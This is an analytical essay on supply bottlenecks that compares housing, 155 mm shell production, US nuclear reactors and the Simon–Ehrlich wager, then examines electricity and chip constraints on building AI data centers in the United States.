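Comparing price with production cost is one way to tell low demand from an inability to expand supply. *The Economic Implications of Housing Supply* (Edward Glaeser and Joseph Gyourko, 2018) makes this comparison for houses, counting construction costs, a normal price for land and a normal profit for the builder. In much of the United States, houses sold for about that total or less. Around San Francisco, a house that would have cost roughly $280,000 to produce in 2013 sold for about $800,000.

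*The Impact of Building Restrictions on Housing Affordability* (2003), an earlier paper by Glaeser and Gyourko, tested whether scarce land explained the gap and found that in expensive cities it often explained only a small part. Suppose a house on a 10,000-square-foot lot sells for $500,000 and would cost $200,000 to build. The lot and the right to have a house on it are then worth $300,000, or $30 a square foot. If land alone were scarce, buyers would also pay about $30 for each extra square foot of garden, because an owner could sell the spare land to a builder. In expensive cities, buyers often paid only about a tenth as much. Most of the $300,000 in this example would therefore be the value of the permission to build.

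Manhattan is a cleaner test because a taller building needs no more land. Glaeser, Gyourko and Raven Saks, in *Why Is Manhattan So Expensive?* (2005), estimated that apartments there sold for about twice what it would cost to build the same space by adding another floor. The city permitted more than 13,000 new homes in Manhattan in 1960, but only about 21,000 in all of the 1990s, even though prices were much higher by then and New York had plenty of builders.

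Louie, Mondragon and Wieland dispute that restrictions explain the growth in prices. In *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth Across U.S. Cities* (2025), they found that when incomes grew, tightly regulated cities added about as much housing as lightly regulated ones, and prices rose by about as much. This finding seriously challenges the usual measures of how freely cities can build. It is less of a challenge to the evidence from the gap between price and cost, which had opened in some cities decades earlier and which competing builders should have closed.

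If every buyer in San Francisco had twice as much money, most of the extra money would go to people who already own homes or building plots. Those owners also vote on building rules, and many would lose money if the shortage ended. People do find a substitute by living somewhere cheaper. The housing bottleneck has therefore held in particular cities for some forty years, while houses elsewhere in the country often sold for little more than they cost to build.

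### Artillery shells

The 155 mm shell is the standard artillery round of NATO armies. It played little part in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and many planners thought it was becoming obsolete, so the US Army ordered few. Reuters' *Years of miscalculations by US, NATO led to dire shell shortage* reports that American output fell below 3,000 shells a month in the mid-2010s. Commanders accepted this partly because, as a former official put it, "it was assumed industry could surge".

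After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States sent Ukraine more than three million shells. The price of a shell in Europe rose from about €2,000 to €8,000, according to Rob Bauer, then head of NATO's military committee. The output and targets below come from Reuters, Defense Daily, UNITED24 Media's *Pentagon goes full throttle*, Minadeo's *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (2025), and Altman's *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (2026), which covers a report by the Pentagon's inspector general.

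| Date | US output per month | Target at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 14,000 | None on this scale |
| 2023 | 20,000 (capacity) | 70,000 by 2025 |
| Early 2024 | Below 36,000 | 75,000 by April 2025 and 100,000 by October 2025 |
| Mid-2024 | 36,000 | 100,000 by late 2025 |
| July 2025 | 40,000 | 100,000 by spring 2026 |
| March 2026 | 36,000 | 100,000, with no firm date |

After four years, output had risen by a factor of 2.6, to barely a third of the target. The Army had spent $4.5 billion on production by September 2025 (Vandiver, 2026). The latest output figure is disputed, since an Army official had cited 56,000 shells a month in February (Breaking Defense, 2026), but even that is far below the target.

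The slowest stage of production changed over time. In 2024 an Army official said that explosives and propellants were still a challenge (Roaten, *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*). The United States had made no TNT since 1986, and the last TNT plant in Europe or North America, in Poland, produced about 10,000 tons a year. A shell takes about 10 kilograms, so the plant's entire output would fill about a million shells a year, while the American target alone was 1.2 million.

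By 2026 the supply of metal shell bodies limited the Army's production of 155mm shells. The Army had counted on a new plant in Mesquite, Texas, to make 30,000 bodies a month. To save time, the contractor adapted machines designed for an older shell. The $469 million plant opened in May 2024, but by March 2026 it had not made a body that met the specification. The Army expected the other three plants to reach 71,000 a month by September 2026. It was also building capacity to fill 140,000 shells a month by the end of 2027, about twice as many as it would have bodies for. Its plan for replacing the missing bodies relies partly on plants that won't be ready until December 2028, according to Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026).

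Years without orders probably made the shortage worse. In 2021, General Dynamics, which makes the shell bodies, warned the Army that output would halve by 2023 without new investment. At one metalworking plant, 83 of the machines were more than fifty years old. Loidolt (2025), in *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production*, found the same pattern in four missiles:

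| Missile | Orders before 2022 | After the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Stinger | No US purchase for 18 years | Missiles ordered in May 2022 not expected before mid-2026 |
| Javelin | Production line barely active | Output up 14% by 2024 |
| GMLRS | Over 26,000 from 2017 to 2021 | Output up 40% by 2024 |
| PAC-3 MSE | Over 1,000 from 2015 to 2021 | Output more than doubled by 2024 |

Four missiles are a small sample, and Loidolt acknowledges that they are neither randomly chosen nor perfectly comparable. The maker of the PAC-3 MSE had also planned much of its expansion before the war, so the increase was only partly a response to the war.

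European output has grown faster, though the figures are less reliable. RFE/RL's *EU undershoots 155mm shell capacity target by more than half* (2024) found that Europe's real capacity might be less than half of what officials claimed. It listed a lack of long-term contracts and shortages of gunpowder and explosives among the causes. By February 2026 the EU's defence commissioner was claiming more than two million shells a year, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Europe actively scales up 155mm shell production, continues supplies to Ukraine* (2026). Even half of that would be over twice the American rate. Russia had an easier start because it had kept old capacity. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia expands large-calibre ammunition production and stockpiles for potential future conflicts* attributes Russia's first increases mainly to restarting idle plants.

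American munitions manufacturers still can't be sure how much the Pentagon will buy. In November 2026, government auditors found that it had no overall plan linking production and funding to what the forces need (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*).

### Nuclear power stations

American utilities ordered more than 200 reactors by 1978 and then none for about thirty years. People cite this gap both as proof that the country can't build reactors and as proof that nobody wanted them. Good evidence supports both explanations, and also a third, that the country lost the skills to build them.

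Slower growth in demand explains many of the cancellations. Electricity use doubled in the decade to 1973, growing by about 7 percent a year, and utilities ordered power stations for another doubling. Over the next ten years, use grew by only about a quarter. Utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, along with many earlier ones. These cancellations were well under way before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, so the accident can't have started them. Utilities also cancelled some coal plants, as one would expect if they needed less electricity than they had planned for.

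Demand alone can't explain why nuclear construction stalled, because utilities still finished many coal plants in the 1980s. The Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) shows that 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost about three times their original estimates on average, before interest. Changing safety rules were one reason. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the cost increase from 1976 to 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising workers, and finds that later plants of a given design tended to cost more than the first. Builders had plenty of recent practice in those years, so lost skill can't explain the early overruns.

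The two causes also reinforced each other. When demand slowed, some utilities deliberately prolonged construction and so paid interest for longer, at the very high rates of the time. Higher costs raised electricity prices, which gave customers a reason to use less.

The main evidence that the United States lost its ability to build reactors comes from the two that Georgia Power and its partners added to the Vogtle plant. In 2012 they expected to pay about $14 billion and to finish in 2016 and 2017. The reactors cost about $35 billion and started commercial operation in July 2023 and April 2024. Westinghouse, which designed them, went bankrupt in 2017. That year the owners of a sister project in South Carolina abandoned it after spending about $9 billion. Few American workers or managers had ever built a reactor, many specialised suppliers had left the business, and the reactor vessels came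 from South Korea.

Vogtle was also among the first plants of a new design, and construction began before engineers had finished the details. China was building many reactors at the time, so its workforce was in practice, but its first reactor of the same design still took more than nine years, compared with a little over ten for each unit at Vogtle. Much of Vogtle's delay therefore probably came from the design rather than a lack of practice. The cost comparison is less clear, because China built its reactors for far less but also has lower wages and prices.

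Demand weakened again when builders had a chance to relearn how to build reactors. Around 2008, American companies applied to build more than two dozen. Then electricity use levelled off, shale gas became cheap, and nearly all the companies dropped their plans. A forecaster in 2008 who blamed the thirty-year gap on a lack of buyers would have been largely right, but could still have badly misjudged how long Vogtle would take.

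### Comparing the nine cases

The table puts these four cases next to the five failed forecasts.

| Case | Price signal | Spare capacity | Slowest stage | Substitutes | Legal limits | Years to adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat, 1898 | Very low prices | Unploughed land | Opening new land; fixing nitrogen | Synthetic fertilizer | Minor | 15 to first ammonia plant; 33 to glut |
| Rubber, 1942 | Synthetic cost over three times the peacetime price of natural | Almost none | Butadiene | Synthetic rubber; less driving | Minor | About 2 |
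| US oil, 1956 | Severalfold rise in the 1970s | Little by 1970 | Extracting oil from dense rock | Imports | Price controls until 1981 | 48 from the 1970 peak |
| Internet electricity, 1999 | No sign of shortage | Not tested | None | More efficient equipment | Minor | None needed |
| Rare earths, 2010 | Some prices up tenfold | A mothballed mine | Processing outside China | Catalysts and magnets that use less | Chinese export quotas | 2 to 3 for prices |
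| Clock speeds, 2004 | Buyers paid extra for speed | None | Removing heat | Parallel cores | None | Over 20 so far |
| Costly cities' housing | Price two to three times cost | Builders, but few permitted sites | Permission | Other cities | Main cause | About 40 so far |
| Shells, 2022 | Fourfold rise in Europe | Little in the West | Explosives, then metal bodies | Drones; older shells | Environmental and contracting rules | Over 4 so far |
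| US reactors | Costs tripled; little need for more power | Surplus power stations in the 1980s | Skilled construction and design | Coal, then gas | Licensing | Over 40 so far |

A sharp price rise was not a reliable sign that a bottleneck would hold. Some rare-earth prices rose much more than San Francisco house prices, but fell most of the way back within three years.

A better sign of whether a bottleneck would hold was whether someone was already producing the input, or a replacement for it, in another way. The Soviet Union was making synthetic rubber before 1942, and California had a rare-earth mine ready to reopen. No one was producing shale oil in a comparable way in 1970, and American oil output took 48 years to recover. Clock speeds fit the pattern if we consider computing as a whole, because IBM was already selling a dual-core server chip in 2001.

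Legal limits lasted when they covered every producer who could supply the market. San Francisco's planning rules, for example, apply to anyone building a house in the city. But China's export quotas applied only to producers in China, so higher prices drew in producers elsewhere.

Low initial output did not show how quickly production could grow. American factories made hardly any synthetic rubber before 1942 and few shells before 2022 because there were few buyers for either. Expanding rubber production took about two years, while expanding shell production has taken more than four. The rubber programme had priority in a country at total war and two ways of making the main ingredient, whereas the shell programme relied on a single plant with an unproven process for 30 percent of its target.

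All these signs are easier to see in hindsight. A table with nine cases and six columns was bound to show some pattern, so forecasters should treat this one as a list of things to check.

### What the Simon–Ehrlich wager proved

The choice of cases can also mislead. Suppose half of all shortage forecasts fail, and writers retell half of the failures but only a tenth of the forecasts that came true. Then 83 percent of the forecasts readers know about would be failures. The bet between Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich is the best-known example of a failed shortage forecast, and researchers have since tested how much its outcome depended on the dates it covered.

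In 1980 Ehrlich and Simon bet on the prices of five metals, which Ehrlich chose because he expected them to become scarcer: chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. They put $200 on each and agreed that whoever was wrong about inflation-adjusted prices would pay the difference in 1990. All five became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Many people took this as proof that shortages of natural resources solve themselves.

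In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) ran the same bet over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of the 99 periods, with an average gain of 12.8 percent. The decade the two men chose was one of the fifteen worst for him. His best result would have come from a bet starting in 1998.

This doesn't show that Ehrlich was right either. The 99 periods overlap, so a single boom in metal prices can be counted up to ten times. The data cover only about eleven separate decades, and 61.6 percent of eleven is about seven. A fair coin lands heads at least seven times in eleven tosses about 27 percent of the time.

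The result also depends on how one measures price. Human Progress' *Luck or insight?*, which is sympathetic to Simon, measured it in the hours a manual worker would need to work to buy the metals. By this measure, Simon won 54.2 percent of 110 periods, and 69.9 percent excluding years when the United States was at war. Wages have grown much faster than consumer prices since 1900, so this measure favours Simon. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) found that Ehrlich should have won more often than not if he had chosen his metals carefully.

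Metal prices over ten years are a poor test of whether supply can grow. A surge in demand can raise them while mines are expanding quickly, and a recession can lower them while mines are closing. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) found that the five metals cost roughly as much after inflation as they did in 1900, although the world now produces about 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel. That is much better evidence for Simon's view than the bet he won, but it is weak evidence about any one decade, and most bottleneck claims about AI cover ten years or less.

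Finding out how often such claims hold would require a list of forecasts drawn up before the results were known. For example, a researcher could take every material that a government called critical in a given year and check them all ten years later, including the forgotten ones.

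## Electric power for AI in the United States

The best-known argument from flat output in AI is about electricity. American electricity use barely changed from 2005 to 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), while China came to generate more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Many people conclude that America has lost the ability to build power stations and that China will therefore win the race to develop AI. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, made a version of this argument in November 2025. *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about the race to human-level AI, includes a chart comparing America's flat electricity supply with China's rapidly growing supply.

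### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) objects that people who make this argument haven't checked whether Americans wanted more power. After inflation, average electricity prices had hardly changed in twenty years. The grid also had spare capacity most of the time, because utilities build for the few hours when demand peaks, such as during a heatwave.

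Epoch AI then asked whether the country could meet AI's future power needs. It expected American AI data centers to need 30 to 80 gigawatts by 2030 and tested an aggressive case of 100 gigawatts, although it later called 100 its best projection in the same article. One hundred gigawatts is about 10 percent of the country's peak capacity. Adding that much in four or five years would require capacity to grow 2 to 3 percent a year, the fastest rate since about the 1980s.

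| Source | Total | What AI could count on |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | Over 200 GW of turbines from two manufacturers by 2030 | About 80% of whatever goes to American data centers |
| Solar | 200 GW in five years at the 2024 rate | About 40 GW |
| Flexible demand | 76 GW if data centers cut their yearly use by 0.25%, 126 GW if they cut it by 1% | Tens of gigawatts, perhaps over 100 |
| Geothermal | 40 GW by 2035 | Hundreds of megawatts by 2028 |

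The gas figure greatly overstates the capacity available to AI in the United States. The two manufacturers, GE Vernova and Siemens, sell turbines worldwide, and American customers provide about 40 percent of GE Vernova's revenue and 20 percent of Siemens'. If those shares also hold for turbines, about 70 of the roughly 245 gigawatts they plan to make from 2026 to 2030 would go to the United States. Grid planners would count on less than 60 of those 70 gigawatts at peak, and ordinary utilities want turbines too. Mitsubishi, the third large manufacturer, would add to the American supply. American developers could also outbid foreign buyers, but AI already accounts for about 65 percent of Siemens' recent orders, so there may be few other buyers to outbid.

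Solar panels are easy to get, but permits and grid connections are hard to get, and panels produce nothing at night. Epoch AI therefore counted only a fifth of their capacity. It also discussed a proposal to run data centers off the grid on solar power, batteries and some backup gas. Such systems might supply over 1,000 gigawatts in the Southwest, but Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data center that would run mainly on solar power.

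Flexible demand means that customers use less power when the grid is under the most strain. New data centers could then draw on power stations that stand idle the rest of the year. Cutting a data center's annual power use by 0.25 percent equals 22 hours a year without any power. The study Epoch AI cites spreads the cut over about 85 hours, during which data centers would use about a quarter less power. Google has agreed to reduce its demand at times of strain in Indiana and Tennessee. Nobody has tried flexible demand at anything close to 76 gigawatts, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the estimate may be too optimistic.

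Epoch AI argues that the chips in a leading data center cost about ten times as much as the power, so by the Hicks–Marshall rule, developers would keep buying power even if its price tripled. They can also pay more to get power sooner. Small gas turbines based on jet engines can cost over 50 percent more than a large, efficient plant, but they can be running 18 to 24 months after the order, compared with 36 to 48 months for a large plant. Epoch AI concluded that power shortages would probably delay data centers by months, not years.

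A very large training run may also need all its power at one site, perhaps 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. Epoch AI thought developers could find sites with that much power or split a run between several.

### What flat prices and idle plants show

Regulators approve much of the retail price of electricity and cap wholesale prices, so a flat price is weaker evidence here than it would be for jars. In one part of Texas, regulated costs made up 40 percent of the average household's bill in 2025, according to Works in Progress.

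Other evidence supports Epoch AI's account of the past. In *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Rob Gramlich, who runs the consulting firm Grid Strategies, says utilities expanded so much in the 1980s and 1990s that they had capacity to spare when demand stopped growing. Even analysts who think power is now the main bottleneck agree that demand was nearly flat.

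The spare capacity at quiet hours is much weaker evidence, because any grid built for peaks has idle plants the rest of the time, even if it can't meet the peaks. In 2024, 42 percent of the capacity on the main Texas grid was unused half the time. Yet its operator, ERCOT, forecasts that the grid won't have enough power to meet demand in summer 2028.

Even if Epoch AI is right about the past, low demand then doesn't show that builders can speed up now. Epoch AI writes that America "hasn't really tried" to meet a surge like this one, and infers that many easy options remain. That may be true, but Gramlich concludes from the same decades of low demand that the industry "got out of practice". Testing whether builders can speed up requires evidence from a period when American companies did try to build quickly.

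### The gas-plant boom

From about 1998 to 2004, American companies built gas-fired power stations faster than ever before. From 2001 to 2005, they added over 220 gigawatts of capacity, mostly gas, or about 44 gigawatts a year. At the reliability rating Epoch AI uses for gas, three years at that pace would cover AI's 100 gigawatts.

The boom shows that American builders can respond quickly when they expect to make money, but higher demand alone would produce a smaller response. Many states had just opened their power markets to independent companies, which made it easier to build at any given price. Grid connections were also much quicker than they are now.

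Repeating the boom would require far more turbines than American buyers now get. GE Vernova and Siemens together planned to make about 42 gigawatts of turbines for the whole world in 2026, slightly less than the United States alone installed in an average year of the boom.

How the boom ended helps explain why manufacturers don't just build more factories. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than the builders had expected, and gas became expensive. The power companies NRG and Mirant went bankrupt in 2003, Calpine followed in 2005, and turbine orders collapsed. GE misjudged the market again in the following decade and announced 12,000 job cuts in its power division in 2017. A manufacturer with that history has good reason to expect a large loss from an idle factory, and under the newsvendor rule it should then build for less than the demand it expects. GE Vernova's planned increase from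 20 gigawatts a year in 2026 to 24 in 2028 seems to reflect this caution. Siemens is expanding faster, from 17 gigawatts a year in 2024 to over 30 in 2028.

### The case that power is the binding constraint

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. The paper makes a serious case, even though OpenAI funded it and would benefit from the federal help it recommends.

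CSIS measures the grid by the power it can rely on at peak. Since 2010 the country's nominal generating capacity has grown by 172 gigawatts, to 1,318, but much of the new capacity was wind and solar, which replaced coal. PJM, the largest American grid operator, rates each type of plant by its likely output when the grid is most at risk: 95 percent for nuclear, 84 for coal, 78 for gas, 34 for onshore wind and 13 for solar. By those ratings, which CSIS applied, replacing one gigawatt of coal takes about six and a half gigawatts of solar. Reliable capacity has therefore stayed flat since 2010 and may have fallen. California, Texas and the Southeast all ran short of power during extreme weather between 2020 and 2022. CSIS concludes that the country has effectively no spare capacity and that every new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of reliable supply nearby.

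Developers' behaviour also suggests that money alone doesn't solve the problem. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, a new site may wait up to seven years for power. According to CSIS, hyperscalers couldn't get enough electricity for the chips they already had, though others expect chips to run short before power does. In Memphis, the grid could reportedly supply Elon Musk's company xAI with only 8 megawatts at first, so the company rented gas generators that cost far more to run than a large power station.

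New power stations also have to wait for a grid connection. The median wait rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress. Grid operators check whether each new plant would overload any lines, then charge the developer for upgrades. They mostly take requests in order of arrival and charge little for a place in the queue, so developers file speculative requests and sometimes enter the same project at several sites. When one project withdraws, the operator may have to redo the studies for those behind it. One wind farm was already running when a new study raised its upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million.

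Interconnection queues are a poor measure of how much developers will build. Developers have withdrawn 72 percent of the requests made since 2000. By October 2025, data centers had requested 143.5 gigawatts from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, whose record demand was 85.9 gigawatts. But projects that nobody will build still delay the serious ones while they remain in the queue.

Equipment is also slow to arrive. A gas plant can take as little as a year to build, but CSIS expected a developer who ordered a turbine in 2025 to wait until 2030 or later for the finished plant. By 2024, large transformers, which change the voltage between power lines and a site, commonly took two to four years to arrive. A data center with its own generators needs fewer new grid connections but may still need transformers on site.

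Local opposition can stop or delay a project even when the equipment is ready. Epoch AI mentions a transmission line that needed approval from 1,700 landowners. CSIS describes a line through Maryland that would bring power to Northern Virginia. PJM has approved it, but it faces political resistance in Maryland. Both parties have also complained that data centers raise electricity bills. Those complaints can restrict supply indirectly, because politicians who hold prices down also reduce the incentive to build.

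CSIS and Epoch AI reach different conclusions about spare capacity because CSIS is describing the peak and Epoch AI the rest of the year. If a developer insists on full power in every hour, its data center needs new reliable capacity, as CSIS says. A data center that can use less power for 85 hours a year may not need it, provided that the local wires can carry the load. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether developers will accept these reductions.

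Losing 0.25 percent of a year's computing is a small sacrifice for a data center if it can open even a month earlier. But when PJM proposed a scheme that could have forced data centers to take part, their operators objected that it singled them out for worse service. PJM has since been developing a voluntary scheme that would connect large customers without their own generation sooner if they accept cuts when the grid is under strain. Power stations can similarly connect sooner by giving up the right to deliver at peak, but outside Texas few owners want to, because they would lose the payments for being available.

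The two sides also disagree less about the long run than their papers' titles suggest. CSIS's claim is mainly about the years to 2030. It thinks the engineering is not difficult and points out that the United States built 43 reactors with 52 gigawatts of capacity from 1982 to 1991.

### New supply in 2026

American developers added 53 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, the most since 2002, and planned to add 86 in 2026, according to *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) from the EIA, the federal energy statistics agency. Such plans usually run late. In August 2025, developers still expected to add 64 gigawatts in 2025, according to EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity will come from solar* (2025).

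| Added in the first half of the year | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 12.0 GW | 11.5 GW |
| Batteries | 5.9 GW | 8.2 GW |
| Onshore wind | 2.7 GW | 5.5 GW |
| Gas | 1.7 GW | 2.7 GW |

The figures come from two Inside Climate News articles, *Solar and Batteries Lead US Power Plant Additions by a Lot* for 2025 and *So Much Solar* (2026) for 2026. First-half additions rose from about 22 gigawatts in 2025 to 28 in 2026. If the first half makes up the same share of the year as in 2025, the 2026 total will be about 66 gigawatts, a large increase but well short of 86. Two New Mexico wind farms that had been in development for about a decade account for 3.65 gigawatts of the new supply, so the underlying growth is slower than it looks.

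Much less of this capacity can be counted on at peak demand. By the PJM ratings that CSIS used, the solar, wind and gas plants from the first half of 2026 would provide about 5.5 gigawatts at peak. Counting batteries at half their capacity, a rough assumption, brings the total to nearly 10. Epoch AI's 100 gigawatts over five years would take 10 every six months, and the total needed is higher because Gramlich estimates that data centers are only about half of the growth in demand, and some old plants will close. At this pace, new plants alone would fall well short of Epoch AI's high case, though PJM's ratings probably undervalue solar in sunnier regions. Flexible demand, delayed coal closures or a later wave of gas plants would have to provide the rest.

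The wave of new gas plants hadn't arrived by mid-2026. Developers planned to add only 6.3 gigawatts of gas capacity in the whole year, though they have announced much more for the end of the decade, including a 7.6-gigawatt plant in Texas that would mainly supply Amazon. Batteries have responded fastest. EIA (2026) puts their total capacity at nearly 52 gigawatts in mid-2026, after it grew an average of 70 percent a year for three years.

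### Prices in the largest power market

PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. In its capacity auctions, power stations and other suppliers promise to be available in a future year. The total cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year, which led state governors to push for a price cap. The next three auctions all ended at the cap.

| Year supplied, from June | Price per megawatt per day | New plants and upgrades | Shortfall against PJM's target |
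|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $329 | 2,668 MW | None |
| 2027 | $333 | 774 MW | About 6,500 MW |
| 2028 | $325 | 525 MW | 6,831 MW |

The first price, reported by the American Public Power Association, was up from $270 in the previous auction. The shortfall figures come from PJM (2026), and the figures for new capacity come from Power Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*. PJM calculated that the latest price would have been about $555 without the cap. It expects to maintain the power supply, but with a reserve of 14.7 percent, below its 20.6 percent target.

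High prices and shrinking additions are consistent with producers being unable to expand, which seems roughly true over two years. But the latest auction took place only 23 months before the supply year, and a large gas plant takes at least three years to build, so the auction couldn't show what producers would do with more time. The price cap also reduced the reward for expanding. Developers have asked to connect 220 gigawatts of projects in PJM's latest round of studies. If they withdraw the same share as in the past, about 60 gigawatts would remain, nearly nine times the shortfall.

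The prices may also exaggerate the shortage. PJM's independent market monitor attributed nearly half of the $63.6 billion cost of four capacity auctions to data centers (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). But Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros rebuilt PJM's model of how much capacity it needs, and argue in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (2026) that errors in the model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells its own model of the grid.

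PJM measures its shortfall against a forecast of demand, and that forecast has been falling. In January 2026, PJM cut its forecast for the 2028 summer peak by 4,414 megawatts, partly because it had begun to vet data center requests more strictly, Power Magazine reported. PJM had planned an emergency purchase of about 6,800 megawatts to cover the shortfall. By November, after utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that PJM might need as little as 630 megawatts, Howland (2026) reports in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*.

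Some of the original shortfall was probably a demand-side error, but some may reflect limited supply, because a data center that can't get power or chips by 2028 also disappears from the 2028 forecast. According to Utility Dive, Jefferies interpreted the January cut as delays and "NOT weakness in demand". Under the plan that PJM (2026) filed in October, the cost of the emergency purchase falls on areas in proportion to their forecast growth in large customers. This also gives utilities a reason to leave out any data center they aren't sure about, much as a deposit discourages duplicate orders.

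The purchase, due to begin in March 2027, will offer contracts of up to 15 years at an average of up to $555 per megawatt per day. That moves much of the risk from builders to customers, but it may not be enough to get plants built. An analyst at the bank BNP Paribas estimates that a large gas plant costs about $3,000 per kilowatt. The contract would pay about $203 per kilowatt a year, or 7 percent of that cost, so the owner would also need good profits from selling electricity.

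### What developers have been able to build

The largest AI data centers have kept growing. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. In November 2026, the largest site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. xAI's Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824, up from about 300 in April. If the trend continues, the largest site will reach 10 gigawatts in mid-2029, in time for the biggest training runs that Epoch AI projects for 2030.

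The record shows only what power the best-supplied developers can get, and they may be getting it at the expense of others. These developers also rely heavily on their own generators. xAI's gas turbines in Memphis could supply 422 megawatts, and the Abilene site also has gas generation. Works in Progress reports that 62 percent of data centers are considering off-grid power.

Ordinary projects are doing worse. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Osmonbekov that 50 to 60 percent of data center projects will probably miss the one-to-two-year schedule their developers want. This is one insurer's prediction, and some projects will be late because they lack financing. Power projects that opened in 2025 had requested a grid connection a median of five years earlier.

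So far, Epoch AI's "months, not years" claim fits developers who can choose their location and pay for their own generators, while CSIS's account fits those who need a full grid connection in Northern Virginia before 2030. Even a delay of months matters when the industry is growing this fast. If the largest site doubles in size every ten months, opening each new site six months late makes the largest one at any given date about a third smaller than it would have been.

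## AI chips and memory

A data center with enough power still needs chips, and in 2026 many developers found chips harder to get. C.C. Wei, the head of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, said in January that cloud companies had been arranging their power supply for five or six years and wanted TSMC to fix the silicon shortage first. The cloud companies had a reason to say this because they wanted TSMC to build more, but TSMC also checked the supply of turbines, racks and cooling equipment and found no shortage.

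Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, which quotes Wei's remarks, argues that the chip shortage began with a misjudgment of demand. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from early 2026, Dylan Patel argues that a harder limit will come later in the decade. Patel runs SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip industry.

### From lithography machine to accelerator

AI models run on accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of multiplications at once. Companies such as Nvidia and Google design them, and TSMC makes most of them. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026) puts TSMC's share of the advanced logic chips in AI servers at more than 90 percent.

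A chip factory, or fab, makes many chips at a time on a silicon disc called a wafer. A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and other machines then add or remove material along the pattern. A wafer made with TSMC's 3-nanometer process goes through about 70 rounds of this, by Patel's count, and 20 of them need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, at $300 million to $400 million each.

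Memory makers run their own fabs to produce DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. They stack some of it into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which delivers data fast enough to keep an accelerator busy. In the packaging stage, TSMC mounts the processor and its HBM close together on one base.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | Customers order about two years ahead; each machine takes many months to ship, reassemble and test |
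| Logic wafers | TSMC | Two to three years for a fab; five to seven for a new process and its fabs |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | About two years for a fab |
| Packaging | TSMC | Less than for a fab |
| Data center | Hyperscalers | Under a year once building starts |

Epoch AI's longer figure of four to five years for a cutting-edge chip factory probably includes planning and the gradual increase to full output. Wei expected TSMC's spending in 2026 to add almost no capacity that year and only a little in 2027.

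The worst shortage has moved between stages of production several times. In the interview, Patel and the host place it in packaging around 2023 and 2024, and in power and data centers in 2025. Companies could expand those stages fairly quickly, so the shortage moved to wafers and memory, where new capacity requires new fabs. Patel expects fab space to be the main limit in 2026 and 2027, and EUV machines from 2028 or 2029. A shortage can also return to an earlier stage. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's Wei said packaging capacity was so short that it was limiting customers' growth, and welcomed a competing technology.

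AI companies avoided a wafer shortage for years partly by taking capacity that had served phones and PCs, but that source is running out. Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, according to Patel. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, made up 68 percent of TSMC's revenue and smartphones only 21 percent. In the earlier diversion example, a group that bought 5 percent of an input faced an elasticity of supply of 11.5. Under the same assumptions, a group that buys 68 percent faces an elasticity of about 0.4. AI chips are only part of TSMC's high-performance computing category, so the elasticity for AI chips alone is somewhat higher.

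### TSMC's years of flat investment

TSMC raised its investment sharply in 2021, when the pandemic had made chips scarce and the company expected 5G to increase sales. Investment then stayed roughly level and fell slightly in both 2023 and 2024, to about $30 billion a year. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the hyperscalers' investment soared soon afterwards. A fab takes two to three years to build, so TSMC's customers were short of chips in 2026 because it hadn't started enough fabs in 2023 and 2024.

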